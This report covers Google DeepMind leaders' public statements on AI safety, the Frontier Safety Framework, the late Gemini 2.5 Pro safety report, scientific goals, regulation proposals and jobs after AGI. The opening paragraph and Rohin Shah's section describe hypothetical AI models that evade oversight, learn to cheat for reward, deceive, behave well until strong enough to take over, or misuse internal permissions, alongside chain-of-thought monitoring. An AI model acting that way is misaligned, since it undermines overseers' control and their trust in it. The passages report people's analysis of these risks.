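Version 3.1 also introduced lower "tracked" levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from use inside Google, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought. Such monitoring brings a version of Legg's idea into company policy, though to check a suspect model rather than to make it good.

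The rules leave a lot to judgement. When a model reaches a misuse level, the company may consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and less protected, since releasing its own would add little risk. That makes sense for one release, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful would set the standard for all. An "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the section on governance is one paragraph long. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but called that section "thin" and pointed out that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

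### A complaint about missing plans

Stein-Perlman thought Hassabis seemed reasonable in the August 2024 interview, but was somewhat disappointed that he said so little about risks and safety plans. The complaint was fair, because Google DeepMind had advertised a discussion of "the need for rigorous AI safety measures". By Stein-Perlman's account, Hassabis named the two main dangers without elaborating. He described releasing models in stages, starting with attacks by the company's own testers, followed by a closed trial and then public release. His plan for an AGI smarter than its makers relied largely on developing better ideas later.

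Two weeks after that interview, the show devoted an episode to safety. Google DeepMind's *AI Safety...Ok Doomer* (2024) is a 38-minute conversation with Dragan that, according to the company's description, covers alignment, existential threats and whether AI can work for everyone. The two recommended readings, the framework announcement and the 2024 paper "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities", contain much more of a plan than Hassabis had offered.

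Iason Gabriel's episode on AI assistants and Flynn's two on cybersecurity covered related subjects. Flynn had helped announce the framework's third version 17 days before his first episode (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). In a later interview, Legg made the most specific proposal for making an AGI safe. He also told Fry that the company might withhold a model, but didn't explain what result would lead to that or who would decide.

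### What Shah told another podcast

Rohin Shah, the company's head of AGI safety and alignment, answered the second question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast about careers and global problems. Wiblin, the host, recorded it on 4 December 2025, a week before Legg's episode came out, but it wasn't released until June 2026. Shah was speaking for himself rather than the company.

The audience's most common question was whether Shah's team could veto a model. He said the team's role is advisory. If he sees a problem, he takes it to Dragan, who by then also co-led the later stage of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule her. Shah objected to the question's assumption that safety staff and their company are opponents. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information.

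He also explained why a company that cares about safety may still be slow to act. A new Gemini model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed and languages, and improving one can unexpectedly damage others. The company can make only a few safety changes at a time, so he advised outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile.

He was fairly optimistic about misalignment. He thought catastrophe was plausible enough to justify his career but had seen no argument that it would happen by default. Developers might well accidentally train a model to deceive, but he expected the training tasks to last a month at most. The model would then most naturally learn to cheat for a reward within that time, whereas taking over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He conceded that short-term cheating might grow into something larger, and that an AI might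 behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. The good behaviour of current models did little to reassure him, because they were not yet clever enough to pose the problems that worried him, such as reasoning too alien for people to follow.

Shah was more sceptical than Legg about testing before release. Companies want to launch quickly, which pressures testers to choose fast tests over good ones. He argued that capabilities grow smoothly enough that a recent test of the previous model is sufficient, provided the warning threshold is low enough. A model's tendency to behave badly can change much more abruptly, so he wanted that tested before launch. The framework published the following April requires more testing than he argued was necessary. Each new frontier model must have a capability assessment before its first public release, although later versions may go without one.

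The company's head of AGI safety preferred outside audits to promises, because a company can drop a promise. He approved of the first framework's never having used the word "commit", and said this made Google's statements easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. He named AI Lab Watch as his favourite safety scorecard. Its creator, Stein-Perlman, had found the chief executive's interview thin on safety.

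### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to outsiders. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that this appeared to violate pledges made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

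The company replied that the release was "experimental", that it had already run safety tests and that a model card would follow. But by then it had offered the model to all its free users, so the label meant little. The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and at first did not mention outside testers. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, the company added a reference to them on 28 April without naming any. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) dated a longer report to late June.

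Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter of protest that August. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, the company then named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after release. The pledge to report a model's capabilities set no deadline, so Google can argue that it technically kept the pledge. The lawmakers wanted the company to fix this by defining deployment as the moment the public gains access.

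The delay shows how hard it was for anyone outside Google to check the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weakens Shah's case for trusting the company's careful wording. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous or that Google had failed to test it. Google was not unusual in this. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

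### Agents

In the last episode of 2025, Fry asked Hassabis what made him most apprehensive about the coming decade. He named agents, because they would act more independently than existing systems and so carry more risk. He was "quite worried" about what they might be able to do in two or three years, and said the company was working on cyber defence for an internet with perhaps millions of them.

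Shah was more concerned about what a misaligned model might do inside its own company. He told 80,000 Hours that it could cause trouble more easily there, where it has many permissions, than among the public, where it can't reach its own trained parameters. Version 3.1 of the framework partly accounts for this. Once a model reaches the stealth level or one of the AI-research levels, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before putting it to high-risk uses inside Google or releasing it to the public. For the misuse levels, the framework requires that judgement only before public release.

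## Scientific benefits, competition and regulation

Hassabis wants to build AGI, despite these dangers, mainly because of what it could do for science. According to the listener's notes on the August 2024 interview, he expected it to cure all diseases and solve the problems of energy and climate. The notes don't include details of how people would live afterwards.

He chooses scientific problems by looking for "root nodes", problems whose solution opens up many others. In December 2025, Fry recalled the idea from their first interview and asked him how the work was going. He offered AlphaFold as proof that the approach could work and fusion as one of the next attempts.

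### AlphaFold and fusion

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could read a protein's sequence fairly easily, but finding its shape by experiment often took months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. In 2020 it came close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a test whose organisers kept the true structures secret. In its introduction to a 2026 conversation between Hassabis and Manyika, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences called this the solution to a fifty-year grand challenge.

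It deserves the name "root node" because so many biologists need protein structures. They have used AlphaFold to help map the nuclear pore complex, a large protein assembly that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used AlphaFold's predictions to design new proteins, according to the notes to the November 2025 episode with Jumper from Google DeepMind. That episode also covered why drug design needs more than structures. A chemist still has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, reaches the right part of the body and does no serious harm, and then test it in patients.

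Fusion is at a much earlier stage. It releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In the StationLM transcript, Hassabis describes a deeper partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a start-up building a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot plasma inside magnetic fields. Google DeepMind wants to help control the plasma and perhaps design materials for the machine. Hassabis says that if energy became clean and almost free, countries could remove salt from seawater nearly anywhere and make rocket fuel by splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen.

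Much of this depends on energy becoming "almost free". A fusion plant's fuel may cost little, but its owners must still pay for the plant, so a working reactor could produce expensive electricity. Biologists could also use AlphaFold's predictions as soon as they downloaded them, whereas better plasma control is only one part of a reactor that somebody has to build.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science work, told Sequoia Capital that AI has most impact where people can evaluate its answers objectively, quickly and on a large scale, which helps explain the difference. Protein structures met that condition because biologists had already solved many thousands by experiment. Fusion partly meets it, since a simulator can score millions of ideas for controlling plasma, but researchers need a real machine to confirm them. Curing a disease meets it least well because a clinical trial can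 take years.

### Results and promises in the science episodes

Google DeepMind's *AI* (2024) calls Kohli's October 2024 episode a "whirlwind tour" of proteins, materials, weather and mathematics. The reading list includes two finished results: GraphCast, a model that forecasts global weather faster and more accurately than conventional methods, and a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The list also includes "millions of new materials", but these were crystals that a model predicted would be stable, and laboratories had made only a small fraction of them.

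The episode of 21 November 2024 came from the AI for Science Forum in London, which Google DeepMind and the Royal Society co-hosted (Manyika, *A new era of discovery*). Hassabis talked to Fry about the nuclear pore complex, enzymes that eat plastic, and quantum computing. Paul Nurse, Jennifer Doudna and John Jumper then took audience questions about the future of AI in science (Google DeepMind, *AI for Science*, 2024).

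| Field | Achieved by the end of 2025 | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | Accurate predictions of most structures | Faster drug discovery and cures for diseases |
| Materials | 2.2 million predicted crystals | Better batteries and a superconductor that works at room temperature |
| Fusion | A partnership and research on plasma control | Cheap, clean power from modular reactors |
| Quantum computing | Machine learning that helps to correct errors | Quantum computers that help AI in return |

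*Deep minds*, by Kundu, who attended, gives the best account of the day's mood. She heard Alison Noble, an Oxford engineer, argue that scientists need training to understand AI's errors. Other speakers worried that poorer countries would miss the benefits. In the closing discussion, Nurse called for deliberate public dialogue about AI, which Kundu saw as a way to address fears and misconceptions before they become barriers. Dialogue can also show that some fears are justified, which is a reason to hold it before important decisions are made.

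Nurse and Hassabis discussed the subject again in June 2026, in The Royal Society's *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*. Their topics included access to computing power and data, and whether other scientists can reproduce results that depend on AI. These issues limit the root-node idea in practice, since a solution opens up work on other problems only for researchers who can use and check it.

### Something lost and something gained

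In December 2025, Fry reminded Hassabis of his remark that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer. She asked whether taking the faster route had meant losing anything. "I think we lost and gained something," he replied.

His original plan was to approach AGI slowly, studying each step and releasing specialised tools such as AlphaFold along the way. Then chatbots worked at scale and people found them useful. He said this created a "pretty crazy race condition", in which companies and even countries rush to overtake each other, making rigorous science harder. He thought his own company was getting the balance right. He listed as gains the extra money for research and public access to AI only a couple of months behind the best systems, which helped governments as well as the public understand it.

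Hassabis has a stake in this race. He told Fry that he lives for competition, and that investors who remembered the dot-com boom found this contest ten times as ferocious. He also told her that Google was well placed to win.

Later in the same interview he said that commercial pressure would encourage good behaviour. A business that rents an AI agent would want to know what it might do and what limits it has, so "cowboy" developers would lose customers to careful ones.

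Both claims can be true, because they apply to different risks. Customers will pay to avoid an agent that deletes their files, leaks their secrets or spends their money without permission. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people. A bank gains nothing directly when its AI supplier makes a model harder to use for designing a pathogen, and it may never learn that a model misbehaved inside the supplier's own laboratory. Laws that made suppliers or customers pay for such harm would strengthen the incentive, but much of the incentive would then come from the law.

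Customers also need information to tell careful firms from careless ones, and they may not have it when a model comes out, as happened when Google was late to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even well-informed customers may accept some extra risk for a better model. Hassabis acknowledged that commercial pressure would not stop rogue states or people building on openly released models.

By 2026 he was emphasizing competition more. At Stanford in May, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and called for regulation quick enough to keep up.

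### What he wanted in 2024

According to the notes on the August 2024 interview, Hassabis thought open publication was almost always good for science, and pointed to Google's release of the transformer design and AlphaFold. He made an exception for technology that can do serious harm as well as good, including AGI. He called releasing open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter, "a one-way door" because a company can't take them back. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can cut off a user who abuses it.

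He said open release was still safe in 2024 but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once systems acted more independently. As a compromise, he proposed releasing open models about a year behind the frontier, roughly as Google was doing with Gemma. The delay would give researchers time to discover what a model can do and prepare defences. But it would not make a dangerous model safe, and the public would gain very little from it if a competitor released an equally capable model in the meantime.

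He wanted governments to be "nimble" in regulating AI. He argued that rules written five years earlier would not have covered generative AI, and that rules written in 2024 might not cover agents. He wanted governments to start by updating existing rules in fields such as health and transport, and by testing the most advanced systems. Rules for those systems might make sense "maybe in a couple years time". He also wanted countries to cooperate, because an AI that one country deploys will not stay inside its borders.

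He favoured doing the last few years of work before AGI in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries jointly fund and run. A shared project would reduce the pressure to cut corners because its members would not be racing each other. It would also require Google and its competitors to hand over their most valuable work, and the notes contain no explanation of how he would persuade them. Once the project had found safe designs, people and countries could have their own personalised AGIs.

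Stein-Perlman, who took the notes, was disappointed by what he called a "sit tight and assess" approach, though he thought it no worse than the rest of the industry's. He suggested governments could already license large training runs in a way that would not go out of date, prepare "pause buttons" for stopping development, or make laboratories reveal more about dangerous capabilities.

His licensing proposal answers part of Hassabis's objection, because a rule based on the size of a training run applies whether the result is a chatbot or an agent. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so governments would have to revise the threshold. Disclosure avoids most of these problems, and the information would have been especially useful to a government that didn't yet know what to regulate.

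In the show's December 2024 episode on regulation, Nicklas Lundblad, Google DeepMind's director of public policy, took a position close to Hassabis's. According to the company's description, he argued for adaptable rules, evidence-based policy and a focus on reducing harm. Two weeks earlier, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) had asked for a regulatory framework "that fosters innovation" in *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality*. Evidence is a sensible basis for rules on harms that have already happened, but evidence about an unprecedented disaster has to come from testing models, and Hassabis had told Fry that the field lacked good tests.

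### Waiting for a warning shot

When Fry asked in December 2025, Hassabis said he worried that people were not moving fast enough. He was surprised by how little international discussion there was, and said existing institutions seemed fragmented and not influential enough. He said five to ten years was a short time to build new ones, and pointed to climate change as a sign of how hard agreement would be.

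Fry then asked if it would take an incident to make everyone pay attention. He hoped not, but thought something might go wrong with a rogue group or an open model. In that case, he hoped the incident would be "medium sized", a warning shot that would let people argue for international standards.

Relying on an accident to change governments' minds is uncomfortable. The accident would have to be bad enough to do that but small enough to recover from, and investigators would have to be able to show that AI caused it. Governments might also respond with hurried rules designed around that one accident.

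Seven months later, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described the cyber risks AI was already creating as warning shots. He said that dangerous cyber abilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models within 18 months. That would be by about January 2028, within the two to four years he had given Fry.

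The US government had already reacted in June 2026, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

### The laws of 2026 and Hassabis's proposal

The two years Hassabis suggested waiting are almost over, and some legislators have already acted. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

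Google reluctantly signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the code and the AI Act could slow AI in Europe. In the United States, Google asked for national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws.

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis set out his own plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, without mentioning any of these laws. He wanted a US standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government regulator. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, and exempt less capable ones. If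 the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

This was a clear change from 2024, when he had wanted to wait. He now proposed to identify frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks, which avoids the problem with counting computation. However, a model can't be scored until it exists. Stein-Perlman's licences would apply before training, whereas Hassabis's main test would come before release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The essay does not mention the "CERN for AI", even though his forecast of AGI around 2030 means that the last few years before AGI have probably begun.

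Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. By September the three companies were preparing to start such a body without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

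According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that reporting, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
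|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | None at the start |
| Testing | The body tests models with federal agencies | Support for outside testers, with the body's own role undecided |
| Open models | Covered if they reach the frontier | Many developers of open models probably outside the first round |
| Start | Ideally before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The lack of government oversight matters most, because FINRA has legal authority to punish a stockbroker, whereas a company could leave a voluntary body. Competitors who agree to slow down may also break competition law. 李 reported that some people in the industry had the opposite worry, that the body would become a barrier to developers of open models.

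Critics wanted the government to write the rules. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the Senate to ask for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. They also urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Hassabis's original plan would have met some of these demands once testing became compulsory, but the companies' version met none of them.

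### Work and money after AGI

Hassabis told Fry that AI's effect would probably be "10 times bigger" than the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times faster, over a decade rather than a century. Taken literally, that means a hundred times as much change each year. He didn't say what he was measuring, so the figure is better read as a sign of how seriously he takes the change than as a forecast.

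He had been reading about the Industrial Revolution and said it eventually brought modern medicine and lower child mortality, but also put groups of people out of work, and workers had to create unions to restore some balance. He hoped societies could prepare for such disruption earlier this time. Preparing would be harder if change came ten times faster, because workers who lost their trade at 40 couldn't wait for the next generation to adapt.

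As an example, Legg told Fry that within a few years, a job that once needed 100 software engineers might need only 20 with advanced AI tools. Each engineer would then produce five times as much. Whether the other 80 lose their jobs depends on how much more software people want. If demand also rose fivefold, all 100 could stay, but if it only doubled, there would be work for 40.

His rule of thumb was that if a person can do a job entirely through a laptop, AI will be able to do at least some of it. This includes well-paid work in law, finance and software. Plumbers are safer for now, because robots are not good enough and will at first cost too much. People whose audience values them as individuals, such as influencers, are also safer.

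Legg doubted that, in the longer term, people could keep exchanging mental and physical work for access to resources, saying this system "may not work the same anymore". He expected far more wealth, so the difficulty would be sharing it. He had told the heads of leading British universities that every department, from law to medicine, should work out what AGI means for its subject.

Fry asked Legg if the result would be massive inequality, with people who have nothing to offer the economy "completely left behind". Legg agreed that the transformation would be massive and said that society needed to think about distribution. She later brought up the 80 engineers and the graduates already struggling to find a first job, but immediately went on to ask which industries would be safe, and he answered only that question. When she pointed out that the jobs he called safe still left out a lot of people,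 he said again that more experts needed to study the problem, but he never said what should happen to the 80 engineers.

Hassabis said Legg was leading the company's work on life after AGI. Hassabis himself thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might be part of the answer, but he saw it as an addition to today's economy rather than a new system. He didn't say who would pay for it. If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, Alphabet is one of the obvious candidates, but neither man discussed taxing such companies or sharing their ownership.

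He was more interested in a form of direct democracy in which people spend voting credits on what they want. A community might choose between a playground, a tennis court and an extra classroom. Someone could then measure how well each choice turned out, and people who had often backed popular results would have more influence in the next vote. This might reward good judgement, but votes would no longer count equally. People with unusual needs would also have less power, such as a disabled resident whose preferred project helps only a few neighbours. Voters would use the system to decide how to spend public money, so it would not by itself replace anyone's wages.

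Hassabis also worried about purpose, which many people find in their jobs and in providing for their families. In his July 2026 essay, he was still asking which economic models would let everyone thrive, and wrote that technologists should not settle such questions alone.
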